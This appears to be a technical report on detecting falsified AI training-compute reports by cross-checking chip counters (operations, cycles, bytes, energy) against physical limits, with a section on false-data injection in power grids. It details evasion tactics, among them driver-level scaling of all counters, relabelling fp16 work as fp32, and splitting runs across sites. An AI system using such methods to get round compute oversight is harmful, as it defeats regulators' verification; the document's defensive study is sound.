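# Cross-checking several chip counters against physical ratios to detect falsified compute reports

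## What a chip's compute report contains and how it could be falsified

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Lawmakers use it as a proxy for the model's capabilities, and two laws now impose duties based on it. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part). The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must also evaluate the model and reduce its risks. California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary.

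Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, that developers can estimate it before training starts. They concede that the link to capability has weakened as developers spend more computation after the main training phase.

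Neither law puts a meter on the chip. The developer works out the total and states it in a compute report. Call the party that owns or runs the chips the operator, and the regulator or treaty inspector who receives the report the verifier. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, describes two ways to do the sum. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

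C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is one chip's peak operations per second, and U is the utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips achieved. For a large language model, the architecture method uses C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data.

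An outsider can often find out roughly how many chips a company has and when they were busy, but utilisation is harder to determine. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models. If 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, run for 45 days, they perform about 7.7×10^24 operations at 20% utilisation and about 2.3×10^25 at 60%. The EU threshold of 10^25 lies between these two totals.

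The Commission accepts any method whose result is, in the provider's best judgement, within 30% of the reported figure. If a provider honestly reports 9×10^24, the true total could therefore be 1.17×10^25. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators demand both estimates and compare them, but the two can differ by a factor of two even when the provider is honest, and they would treat only a gap above tenfold as implausible. They also admit that the comparison cannot detect fraud, because the provider supplies the inputs to both estimates, and this is the main reason to look for measurements from the chip itself.

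### Five quantities a chip could count

A counter is a running total that the chip keeps. Five counters help estimate the size of a training run, but each must be combined with other information to calculate the number of training operations.

| Quantity | What the counter totals | What the verifier still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Additions and multiplications that the chip executes | Which of them were training, and which repeated earlier work |
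| Active cycles | Clock ticks during which the arithmetic units were busy | Operations per tick |
| Memory bytes | Data moving between the chip and its main memory | Operations per byte |
| Interconnect bytes | Data passing between this chip and others | How the developer divided the model among chips |
| Energy | Joules the chip uses | Joules per operation |

Of the five quantities, only operations appear to match the wording of the law, but the count depends on a convention. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI trends, notes that manufacturers' peak figures count this as two operations, while some profilers (programs that tally a model's arithmetic) count it as one. Two reports of the same run could therefore differ by a factor of two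 without either being falsified. Epoch AI also found that profilers overcount some operations, undercount others and skip some entirely.

Active cycles are simpler to count, but the number of operations they represent depends on the numeric format, the way the chip stores a number. Halving the width of the format, from 32 bits to 16 or from 16 to 8, typically doubles the operations per second on the same hardware. The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision, so an operator who trains in an 8-bit format and declares a 16-bit one halves the apparent total without altering the cycle counter. The counter also has to distinguish working cycles from stalled ones. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, which is the main reason utilisation stays well below 100%.

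Byte counts are a less direct measure of arithmetic. The number of operations per byte of memory traffic, or arithmetic intensity, changes with the task and even with how much data the chip handles in each batch. *Telemetry and hardware counters*, a chapter of an online guide to the Apple Neural Engine (the AI accelerator built into Apple's chips), gives an example. In its test, once the working data filled the engine's 2 MB of on-chip memory, intensity fell to 60 operations per byte and speed dropped from 12 trillion to about 4.8 trillion operations per second. A verifier can therefore infer little about the arithmetic from a byte total without knowing the intensity, though the roofline model, in which either arithmetic rate or memory traffic caps a chip's speed, does limit which combinations of reported figures are possible.

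A high count of interconnect bytes is a sign that chips are working on one job, because training a frontier model takes many chips exchanging data at high speed. The amount of traffic depends on how the developer splits the model across chips, and newer methods of decentralised training need less.

Energy is a useful check because someone pays for it and a meter outside the chip can measure it. But energy per operation varies. The guide to the Neural Engine reports about 0.48 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for one sustained workload. Erben and colleagues calculate that designs that store each parameter in a single bit can cut the energy of the arithmetic by a factor of up to about 38 compared with 16-bit arithmetic. A verifier who divides the total energy by the wrong energy per operation gets the wrong number of operations, and only the operator knows which number format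 was used.

### Operations executed and operations that count

Even a perfect operation counter would disagree with an honest report. The factor of 6 in the architecture method comes from two steps that the chip repeats for every token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about 2P operations. The backward pass, in which the software works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about 4P. The algorithm therefore requires about 6P operations per token.

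The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. Developers often discard these results and compute them again when needed, which is called activation recomputation. Repeating the full forward pass once adds 2P operations per token, so the chip executes 8P instead of the 6P the algorithm requires. A run of 10^25 algorithmic operations then appears on the counter as about 1.33×10^25 hardware operations. To reach 1.5×10^25, the chip would have to repeat 3P operations per token, for instance by also redoing work lost to hardware failures. The approximations in the 6PD formula introduce a smaller discrepancy. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues find that the formula and a detailed calculation differ by about 6%.

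The Commission lets providers leave out recomputation, model evaluations, failed experiments whose results they discard, and the training of auxiliary models. But they must include the computation used to generate any synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. A chip cannot make these distinctions, because it multiplies the same matrices in the same way whether the result ends up in a released model or is discarded.

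A counter reading of 1.5×10^25 beside a declaration of 10^25 doesn't by itself show whether the operator is lying. Recomputation and failed experiments may explain the gap, or the operator may be using them as cover. Any rule that compares hardware counts with declared training compute has to allow for honest gaps of this size, so a dishonest operator can hide undeclared training within that allowance.

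### What current chips expose

Operators already collect telemetry, the data a chip reports about itself. On Nvidia's GPUs (the processors that do most AI training), software can read values such as power draw, clock speed and utilisation through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML). Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) collects such readings across a cluster. Both tools serve operators who want their own machines to run well and so have no reason to falsify the readings. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss software of this kind, including DCGM, as the easiest way to learn a cluster's configuration from a cooperative operator. They doubt that a regulator could require an uncooperative operator to use it without creating easy opportunities for tampering.

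Compute reports can also have gaps without any tampering. When several programs share a GPU, the utilisation reading does not show how much of the activity belongs to each, or separate 16-bit training from 8-bit inference (running a finished model). An operator who runs both on the same device has no obvious way to convert even an accurate utilisation figure into a count of training operations. Erben and colleagues would assume the smallest number format throughout, which overstates the total.

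The Apple Neural Engine reportedly comes closer to a multi-counter meter. *Telemetry and hardware counters* lists 24 counters that the engine can keep for each task: 16 for cycles, seven for bytes and one for energy. The cycle counters separate computing from several kinds of waiting. They also separate 16-bit work from 8-bit work, which would help with the format problem above. None of the 24 counters measures the number of operations. The guide's account appears to come from reverse engineering, not from Apple, so it is better evidence that such a design is feasible than that Apple shipped this one.

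The per-task energy value is an estimate from a circuit that the guide calls a digital-power estimator. If an estimator of this kind derives energy from the chip's own activity, the energy figure is not an independent check on that activity. Ordinary software cannot read the per-task values, only totals for the whole engine, such as bytes to and from main memory and millijoules used.

### From the sensor to the verifier

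A counter reading passes through several layers of hardware and software before anyone outside the company sees it. A circuit on the chip detects an event and increments a register, a small storage cell that holds the running total. Firmware, the low-level program inside the chip, reads the register and writes the value into memory. The driver, a part of the host computer's operating system, fetches the value and passes it to management software, which writes a log. The operator then sends the log, or a summary of it, to the verifier.

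The operator controls most of this route, and the later stages are the easiest to corrupt. Editing a log takes no skill. Modifying a driver is more work, but the operator only has to write the change once. The modified driver could multiply every value by 0.8, and the log would then accurately record false numbers. Firmware is harder to replace on chips that check it at start-up. Falsifying readings at the sensors and registers, where the route begins, requires physical tampering. O'Gara and colleagues warn that this is getting easier as the microscopes and ion beams for inspecting and altering chips become cheaper. Still, an operator with tens of thousands of chips would have to repeat a physical attack on a good share of them, whereas a modified driver can be copied to every machine with little effort.

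The Neural Engine, for example, has hardware counters for each task, but software controls whether their values are reported. According to the guide, the firmware writes the values to a shared memory buffer only if a certain setting is on, and an Apple system program turns that setting off for third-party applications. If a user forces it on, the kernel (the core of the operating system) refuses to load the task.

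The core of the attestation designs is a cryptographic signature from the chip, which protects a reading once it is signed but does not protect against earlier changes. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want to protect the counters' path to the secure part of the chip as well as the secure part itself.

Erben and colleagues estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and they suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log from every chip. Averages are a sensible administrative choice, but they make it easy to leave out some chips, and they remove the chip-by-chip detail that might reveal an inconsistency.

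### False numbers and disguised work

The attacks above all put a false number in the report, but an operator can also mislead with true numbers by leaving the counters alone and changing the work. O'Gara and colleagues describe two such tactics: adding irrelevant computation to disguise training, and spreading the work over several data centres or cloud companies. For example, if an operator splits one run among three sites that each perform and truthfully report 4×10^24 operations, the run uses 1.2×10^25 operations in total, but each report is well below the threshold.

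A consistency check tests whether the reported quantities satisfy a relation that honest values must satisfy. It may catch false numbers, because somebody who invents an energy figure may pick one that does not match the reported operations. It cannot detect the three-site run, because those numbers are true and therefore consistent. It also cannot detect a false label. If the operator files a training run under model evaluation, which the Commission exempts, the counters stay accurate and only the description is false. To catch that, the verifier needs to know roughly what counter readings the declared work should produce, or has to rerun part of the work on trusted hardware.

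### Reporting too little and declaring too much

Developers can also falsify reports in either direction, by overstating or understating computation. A developer who wants to stay below a threshold understates it, by an amount that depends on how far the run exceeded the threshold. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, a developer whose run used 1.2×10^25 has to hide only a sixth of the total, which is within the Commission's 30% margin and well within the twofold disagreement between the standard estimates. A developer whose run used 10^26 has to hide nine tenths, which a crude check might detect.

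Under stricter rules, such as a treaty that forbids large training runs, an operator might tell the opposite lie and overstate the chip-hours its declared jobs used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which each data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did. The verifier tests the entries, partly by re-running declared jobs, and the data centre then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. An operator with a secret run would want to attribute that run's chip-hours to declared jobs. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs took 5 million, the operator has to report that they took 7.2 million. The hidden 2.2 million, on H100s at 40% utilisation, come to about 3×10^24 operations, so four such months would carry a secret run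 past 10^25.

A developer who wants to stay under a compute threshold and an operator who wants to hide a secret run can both falsely claim that their chips ran inefficiently. Reporting low utilisation reduces the developer's total, and it explains why the operator's declared jobs took so long. An operation counter that the verifier could trust would expose the false claim in both cases. The operator would then have to invent jobs with the right number of operations and, if the verifier could also trust a byte counter, the right amount of data movement.

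The benefit of metering several quantities at once depends heavily on whether the readings can be trusted. If all five totals pass through the same modified driver, the operator can multiply each of them by 0.8 and leave every ratio among them unchanged. This is the simplest form of coordinated falsification. Each added counter therefore has to be assessed case by case, to determine whether it makes falsification harder or only gives the operator another number to adjust.

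## The physical relations among operations, cycles, bytes and energy

A second counter makes a compute report harder to falsify only if its reading restricts what the first can show. The strength of this restriction depends on the chip. The Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, is a good example because Nvidia publishes its peak rates and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much energy the chip's arithmetic uses. Newer chips have different constants, but the relations have the same form.

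Suppose the verifier receives a report on one A100 over a window of T seconds. The report gives N, the hardware operations executed; K, the active cycles; B, the bytes moved to and from main memory; L, the bytes exchanged with other chips; and E, the energy in joules. (N and L had other meanings in the Commission's formula.) The verifier can time the window with any clock, so T is the only quantity that does not come from the operator's hardware.

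### Operations and cycles

The A100 does most of its AI arithmetic in tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers. According to NVIDIA (2020), in its account of the chip's architecture, the A100 has 108 processor blocks with four tensor cores each, and every tensor core completes 256 fp16 multiply-adds per clock tick. If a multiply-add counts as two operations, the whole chip executes

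c = 108 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 221,184 operations per cycle

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* gives the top clock speed as 1,410 MHz. Multiplying this by the number of operations per cycle yields 312 trillion operations per second, the fp16 peak in the A100 data sheet (NVIDIA, 2021).

The constant c changes with the numeric format:

| Format | Operations per cycle | Peak per second | Most operations in 24 hours |
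|---|---|---|---|
| fp32, on the ordinary cores | 13,824 | 19.5 trillion | 1.68×10^18 |
| tf32 (fp32's range, fp16's precision) | 110,592 | 156 trillion | 1.35×10^19 |
| fp16 or bf16 | 221,184 | 312 trillion | 2.70×10^19 |
| int8 | 442,368 | 624 trillion | 5.39×10^19 |

What a verifier can do with c depends on what makes the cycle counter tick. The most useful design counts issuing cycles: each tensor core adds a tick only when it starts a full instruction, and the chip averages the ticks over all 432 cores. Then

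N = c × K

This is an equality, so an operator who changes N has to change K in the same proportion.

Many activity counters constrain N less tightly. If the counter ticks whenever at least one tensor core is working, a cycle may contain from 512 operations (one core) to 221,184 (all of them), so the reading fixes N only to within a factor of 432. If it also ticks while the chip waits for data, there is no lower limit, and the verifier knows only that N ≤ c × K. The verifier can then use the counter to show that a report claims too many operations, but not that it claims too few.

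The two parties also have to agree on what to count. The data sheet lists a second set of peak rates, twice as high, for matrices in which two of every four entries are zero. The tensor cores reach these rates by skipping the zeros, so the number of operations they execute per cycle does not double. A verifier who counts skipped operations in N has to double the ceiling too, and an operator without such matrices could then overstate N up to the doubled ceiling.

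### Bandwidth ceilings and the roofline

Wires limit traffic much as tensor cores limit arithmetic. For the 80 GB version of the A100 that plugs into a server board, the data sheet gives a memory bandwidth of 2,039 GB per second, a bandwidth of 600 GB per second over NVLink (the connection between GPUs), and a maximum power of 400 watts. Over any window, therefore,

B ≤ 2.039×10^12 × T

L ≤ 6×10^11 × T

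E ≤ 400 × T

In 24 hours the chip can move at most 1.76×10^17 bytes to and from memory and 5.2×10^16 bytes over NVLink, and it can use about 34.6 million joules (MJ).

Engineers usually combine the arithmetic and memory ceilings in the roofline model. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed it to help programmers find out what holds a program back. The model is a single formula:

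attainable rate = min(peak rate, bandwidth × intensity)

Intensity here means operations per byte of traffic between the caches and main memory. Williams and colleagues call this operational intensity, because older work used "arithmetic intensity" for traffic between the processor and its caches. On a graph of speed against intensity, the memory limit is a sloped line and the arithmetic limit is a flat one. They meet at the ridge point, the lowest intensity at which the chip can run at full speed. One of the paper's examples is a two-core AMD processor with a peak of 17.6 billion operations per second and a bandwidth of 15 GB per second, so its ridge point is a little above 1 operation per byte. For fp16 work on the A100, the ridge point is 312/2.039, or about 153 operations per byte.

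It would be natural to treat the roofline as a further check on a compute report, one that links N to B. It isn't, if both numbers come from the report. The reported rate is N/T and the reported intensity is N/B, so the formula requires

N/T ≤ min(peak, bandwidth × N/B)

The first term gives N ≤ peak × T. In the second term, N cancels from both sides, leaving B ≤ bandwidth × T. These are the same two ceilings as before.

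Suppose a chip actually executes 200 trillion operations per second and moves 1,000 GB per second. Its intensity is 200 operations per byte, which is above the ridge point, so the roofline allows 312 trillion operations per second. If the operator halves the reported operation count, the reported intensity falls to 100 and the roofline to 204 trillion. The reported rate falls to 100 trillion, which is 49% of its limit, compared with 64% for the true rate.

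The verifier also cannot tighten the test by adding up the time the chip needs for each task. At full speed, the arithmetic in this example takes 64% of the window and the memory traffic takes 49%. The total is 113% even though the report is honest, because the chip does both at once. NVIDIA added an instruction to the A100 that copies data in the background while the processor blocks are computing.

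The verifier can use the roofline's variables to check a report if it learns the intensity from another source, such as by running a sample of the declared work on a trusted A100. If that program executes 200 operations per byte, an honest operation count N is 200 times the byte count B, and a report with half the operations but all the bytes fails the check. The operator can pass by halving the reported bytes too, if the byte counter is as easy to alter as the operation counter.

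### The least data a multiplication can move

To use one relation between N and B, the verifier needs to know only the type of work. Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. The chip can hold only a limited number of matrix entries, so it has to fetch many of them from main memory more than once. A given number of operations therefore requires moving a minimum number of bytes.

Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, proved that ordinary multiplication of two n × n matrices, on a processor with room for S entries, takes at least on the order of n³/√S transfers. A verifier who wants to compare two numbers also needs the constant in front, which took researchers decades to settle. According to *Red-blue pebbling revisited* (2019), Irony and colleagues derived a bound of n³/(4√2·√S), less a small correction, for each processor's share of the work. That makes the constant about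 0.18. Later work raised it to about 1.84, and Smith, Lowery and colleagues (2017), in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication*, raised it to 2:

reads ≥ 2n³/√S − 2S

The proof divides the program into segments of R reads each, except that the last may have fewer. In one segment the chip can use at most S + R entries, because it may already hold S and it fetches at most R more. Every multiply-add needs one entry from the left matrix, one from the right and one from the result. The Loomis-Whitney inequality limits a chip with x, y and z entries from the three matrices to √(xyz) different multiply-adds. This limit is highest when x, y and z are equal, so a segment contains at most ((S + R)/3)^(3/2) multiply-adds. Setting R = 2S, which gives the strongest bound, makes this S^(3/2). The full multiplication has n³ multiply-adds, so it needs at least n³/S^(3/2) segments. All but the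 last contain 2S reads, so the program makes at least 2n³/√S − 2S reads.

The constant can hardly be improved, because Smith and colleagues also describe a method that comes close to the bound. It keeps a square block of the result on the chip, roughly √S entries on a side, while streaming in the matching strips of the other two matrices. *Red-blue pebbling revisited* tightened the small correction and extended the bound to parallel machines.

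For large matrices, each entry fetched supports at most √S/2 multiply-adds, or √S operations. An fp16 entry takes two bytes, so the ceiling is √S/2 operations per byte. We can be generous to the operator by letting S cover all the memory on the A100's die. Tom's Hardware lists 40,960 KB of level-2 cache and 27,648 KB of registers, and each of the 108 processor blocks has another 192 KB. The total of 89,344 KB holds about 45.7 million fp16 entries. The square root of that is 6,763, so the ceiling is about 3,380 operations per byte.

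That is 22 times the ridge point, so the check is very loose. A chip that executes 200 trillion operations per second has to move at least 59 GB per second, or 3% of its memory bandwidth. The data-movement bound limits N more tightly than the peak rate only when the reported traffic is below 4.5% of the bandwidth. The check would catch an operator who invents a day of full-speed arithmetic without also inventing the memory traffic. It cannot catch an operator who reports too few operations, because a program can always move more data than it needs.

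Even this loose bound has exceptions. The formula gives a positive number only if n is larger than √S, which is about 6,800 on the A100. Kimpson and colleagues ran one of their tests on 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, which are small enough for the inputs to stay in the level-2 cache between repetitions. A chip can repeat such a multiplication with hardly any memory traffic, so an operator could use it as filler to inflate the operation count. The proof also assumes ordinary multiplication. *Graph Expansion and Communication Costs of Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2011) proves a different bound for Strassen's method, which uses fewer multiplications but more additions. The A100 can also compress data on its way to memory, by up to a factor of four according to NVIDIA, so the number of bytes per entry is not fixed.

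### The energy equation

Ceilings of this kind come from what the chip is able to do. Energy is different, because every operation uses some.

A circuit uses energy each time it switches, in proportion to its capacitance and to the square of the supply voltage V. If the chip's circuits have a total capacitance C, a fraction α of it switches on each tick, and the clock ticks f times a second, the switching power is αCV²f. The chip executes c × f operations per second. Dividing the power by that rate gives the energy per operation:

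r = αCV²/c

At a fixed voltage, a faster clock raises power and the operation rate in proportion, so the energy per operation stays the same. However, higher speeds usually need a higher voltage, which raises the energy per operation.

The chip also draws power that does not depend on the work, through leakage, idle circuits and cooling. Call this overhead P0. If the cost of moving data is a separate item, the total over the window is

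E ≈ rN + mB + lL + P0·T

where m and l are the energy per memory byte and per link byte. Kimpson and colleagues use a simpler version in which r includes the cost of data movement. The longer version lets a verifier make use of the byte counters, but only one who knows m and l.

The coefficients all vary. For P0, Kimpson and colleagues found a range of 59.8 to 101 watts, which depends on what the card had just been doing and includes an allowance for meter error. The value of r depends on the numbers being multiplied, because random values switch many more circuits than zeros do. Adding fp16 multiplications of zeros to a fixed workload used 0.77 picojoules (pJ) per extra operation, which is about the minimum for fp16 arithmetic on this chip.

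The paper doesn't give a separate value for m, but one of its comparisons allows a rough estimate. Streaming the matrices from memory, instead of keeping them on the chip, raised the energy per operation by about 4%. Each multiplication involves 17 billion operations and, when streamed, roughly 17 to 25 MB of traffic, which puts m between about 30 and 90 pJ per byte. The estimate is crude because it depends on a small difference between two much larger numbers, but it suggests that memory running at full bandwidth draws roughly 60 to 180 watts. That is too much for a verifier to ignore in a program that moves a lot of data.

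A verifier with one energy total and four uncertain coefficients cannot solve for N, but can divide the total energy by the total number of operations and check whether the quotient is plausible. Kimpson and colleagues measured this quotient by running the same fp16 multiplication on different kinds of data and found 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation. These values already include overhead, so a verifier who multiplies N by one of them and then adds P0·T counts the overhead twice. The range applies only to a busy chip, because a chip that does very little work in a day still uses its overhead energy, and its quotient can be arbitrarily high.

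### One day's report

Suppose an A100 trains a model in fp16 for 24 hours at an average of 200 trillion operations per second, using 1.6 pJ for each. Memory traffic averages 1,000 GB per second. The honest report looks like this:

| Quantity | Honest reading | Ceiling for the day |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.73×10^19 | 2.70×10^19 |
| Issuing cycles | 7.8×10^13 | 1.22×10^14 |
| Memory bytes | 8.6×10^16 | 1.76×10^17 |
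| Energy | 27.6 MJ | 34.6 MJ |

About 5,800 chips working at this rate for 100 days would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations.

Overhead accounts for between 5.2 and 8.7 MJ of the 27.6 MJ, and memory traffic for perhaps 3 to 8 MJ if the guess for m is right. The remaining 11 to 20 MJ or so went into arithmetic and links, an uncertainty of nearly a factor of two even though every reading is true.

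A ceiling limits only how much an operator can claim, so it cannot expose one who declares fewer operations than the chip performed. Only a two-sided relation, which sets a minimum as well as a maximum, can expose underreporting. In the day's report, the issuing-cycle counter and the energy reading both provide one. The counter fixes the operation count N exactly. The energy reading limits N to a range, because 27.6 MJ of fp16 work on a busy chip means at least 27.6 MJ/2.19 pJ = 1.26×10^19 operations and at most 27.6 MJ/1.10 pJ = 2.51×10^19.

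So with a true energy reading, an operator could overstate the day's work by 45%, compared with 56% if the only check were the peak rate on the data sheet. The energy check is therefore only slightly stricter against an operator who wants to attribute a secret run's chip-hours to declared jobs. It matters more against a developer who understates work to stay under a threshold, because it limits how much they can understate and the peak rate does not.

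### Four false reports

The operator changes only the operation count in the first two reports below, both the operation count and the declared format in the third, and every reading in the fourth.

| False report | Operations declared | Ceilings | Issuing cycles | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations halved | 8.64×10^18 | Passes | Fails: the cycles imply 1.73×10^19 | Fails: 3.2 pJ |
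| Operations cut by 27% | 1.26×10^19 | Passes | Fails: the cycles imply 1.73×10^19 | Passes: 2.19 pJ |
| Work relabelled as fp32 | 1.42×10^18 | Passes | Fails if the chip counts cycles by format | Passes: 19.5 pJ |
| Every counter halved, energy included | 8.64×10^18 | Passes | Passes | Passes: 1.6 pJ |

Halving the operations doubles the apparent energy per operation to 3.2 pJ, well above the fp16 maximum of 2.19 pJ. The operator can't explain the excess by saying that the chip stood idle for part of the day. Running 8.64×10^18 operations at the maximum energy per operation uses 18.9 MJ and takes about 13 hours at 400 watts. Eleven idle hours at the highest overhead add 3.9 MJ. The total of 22.9 MJ leaves nearly 5 MJ unexplained.

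A smaller cut would go undetected. If each true operation uses 1.6 pJ, the operator can remove just under 27% of the count before the quotient reaches 2.19, or about a third by also claiming idle time. A developer whose run took 1.36×10^25 operations could then declare slightly less than 10^25, and the energy readings would be consistent with that figure. How much an operator can hide depends on the data. If the real work uses 1.2 pJ per operation, the operator can remove 45% of the count, but if it uses 2.1 pJ, only 4%.

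A truthfully reported count of issuing cycles would immediately reveal either cut. An activity counter gives only the upper bound N ≤ c × K, so with that counter the 27% cut passes every test.

Relabelling is the most powerful of the four lies. By Kimpson and colleagues' measurements, fp32 arithmetic on the A100's ordinary cores uses up to 19.5 pJ per operation. At that rate, 27.6 MJ is enough for only 1.42×10^18 operations, or 8% of the true count. This is also 84% of what the chip could do in fp32 in a day, so it stays within the ceilings. A developer could use this method to declare a run of 10^26 operations as 8.2×10^24, below the EU threshold. The label would not break any physical relation, though it would look odd, since NVIDIA advertises fp16 training as up to 16 times faster than fp32 on this chip and few developers would give that up.

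Counting operations or cycles separately for each format closes the gap. A single cycle counter for all formats is less reliable. The day's 7.8×10^13 issuing cycles would allow 1.08×10^18 fp32 operations at 25.6 pJ each, which is more than fp32 ever uses. But if the real work had used less than about 1.2 pJ per operation, instead of the example's 1.6 pJ, the fp32 label would have passed. The operator could also label the work tf32, which completes half as many operations per cycle as fp16. The declared count would then be half the true one, at 3.2 pJ per operation. Kimpson and colleagues place tf32's energy use between those of fp16 and fp32, so 3.2 pJ may well be acceptable.

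The last report is the coordinated falsification described earlier, with a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.8. It passes every check because the ratios do not change and every total moves further below its ceiling.

Scaling every counter down by the same factor can still be detected, but only when the reduction is large, because the overhead term P0·T depends on the length of the window and does not shrink with the reported work. In the halved report, subtracting the minimum overhead of 5.2 MJ from 13.8 MJ leaves 1.0 pJ per operation for the work itself, which is still above the 0.77 pJ that fp16 multiplication of zeros uses. Scaling every counter to about 36% of its true value would lower the result to 0.77 pJ, and scaling further would imply less energy per operation than Kimpson and colleagues could achieve. A careful operator would avoid the problem by subtracting the overhead first and scaling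 only the rest, or by declaring that the chip was switched off for part of the day.

The operator can halve the energy figure only if it controls the reading. If the energy total reached the verifier by another route, it would still be 27.6 MJ, and the fourth report would fail at 3.2 pJ per operation, just as the first one does.

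## Electricity grids: when redundant meters miss false readings

A false compute report passes when a chip operator changes every counter in proportion. Electricity grids have the same weakness. Grid operators collect more meter readings than they need and check that the readings fit the physical laws linking them, and researchers have worked out exactly which false readings pass. Their results apply to any set of linked meters, including the counters on a chip.

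### How a control room checks its meters

A transmission grid consists of lines that meet at points called buses. Power flows along a line when the alternating voltage at one end runs slightly ahead of the voltage at the other. Each bus has a phase angle, which measures how far ahead its voltage is. In the simplified model engineers use for fast calculation, the flow is proportional to the difference between the phase angles at the two ends of the line. Control rooms usually calculate the angles from power readings, which is called state estimation.

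Let x be the list of q unknown angles and z the list of p readings. Then

z = Hx + e

where H is a table of coefficients that depend on the layout and electrical properties of the lines, and e is the random error of the meters. (H had another meaning in the Commission's formula.) When there are more readings than unknowns, no set of angles fits them all exactly. The control room therefore picks the least-squares estimate, which makes the sum of the squared misfits as small as possible and gives accurate meters more weight:

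x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

Here W holds the weights, one over the variance of each meter's error. The residual is the distance between the actual readings and the ones that x̂ would produce, and the control room raises an alarm if

‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

The threshold τ depends on meter noise. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the squared residual, measured in units of that noise, follows a chi-squared distribution with p − q degrees of freedom. The control room can therefore set τ according to the false-alarm rate it will accept. With two surplus meters (p − q = 2) and a false-alarm rate of 5%, τ² is about 6.

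*Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) gives a small example with five buses and six meters. One bus serves as the zero point for the angles, which leaves four unknown angles. With six readings for four unknowns, the grid has two independent checks. The first is that the power entering the grid at bus 4 must equal the net power leaving bus 4 along its two lines. The second relates the power entering at bus 3 to the flows on three lines.

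If somebody raises the reading at bus 3 by 2 units, the second check fails and the residual grows. But if they also lower the reading for the line from bus 5 to bus 3 by 1 unit, all six readings agree again. The readings now match a grid in which bus 3's phase angle is 1 unit higher than it really is.

### False readings that raise no alarm

Power engineers had known for decades that some errors leave the residual unchanged. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, asked what an attacker could do with them. Suppose the attacker adds a list of changes a to the readings, with a = Hc for some list of numbers c. The estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual is the length of

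(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

This is the same as before, so if the honest readings raised no alarm, neither do the false ones. The entries of c can be as large as the attacker likes.

In the general form of coordinated falsification, the attacker picks a false state of the system, calculates what every meter would read in that state, and reports those values. A better statistical test on the same readings would not detect the attack, because the false readings are exactly what accurate meters would produce in a different but possible state.

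An attacker who controls only some of the meters has to find a nonzero c for which Hc is zero at all the others. Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker with p − q + 1 meters can always do this, because the remaining q − 1 readings are too few to determine q unknowns. They also simulated attacks on five standard IEEE test grids and found that far fewer meters can be enough.

| Test grid | Unknown angles | Meters | Meters that always suffice | Meters needed at the weakest point |
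|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus | 8 | 27 | 20 | 4 |
| 14-bus | 13 | 54 | 42 | 4 |
| 30-bus | 29 | 112 | 84 | 4 |
| 118-bus | 117 | 490 | 374 | 4 |
| 300-bus | 299 | 1,122 | 824 | 4 |

The number in the last column stays at four because each bus has direct lines to only a few others, so changing one angle affects only the meters nearby. An ordinary PC took about a tenth of a second to find the four meters in the largest grid. Attackers who wanted to change one chosen angle and leave the rest alone needed more meters, but in most cases no more than 10. To change ten angles in the 300-bus grid, they needed 55 to 140. Attackers who controlled meters at random needed about 40% of the meters in the 300-bus grid to be almost sure of success.

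These are simulations of a linear model, and the attacker has to know H. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that daily maintenance changes a grid's layout and that normally only the control centre has the current one. They also expect the attack to have less effect on large grids, where the linear model is less accurate. But Bi and Zhang cite an experiment on a state-of-the-art estimator in which false readings biased a result by more than 50% without triggering an alarm.

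The longer paper also describes attacks that do not satisfy a = Hc exactly. The control room has to tolerate some residual because even untampered meters are noisy. An attacker can use that tolerance to add further error, and can add more when the tolerance is wider.

### Which readings to protect

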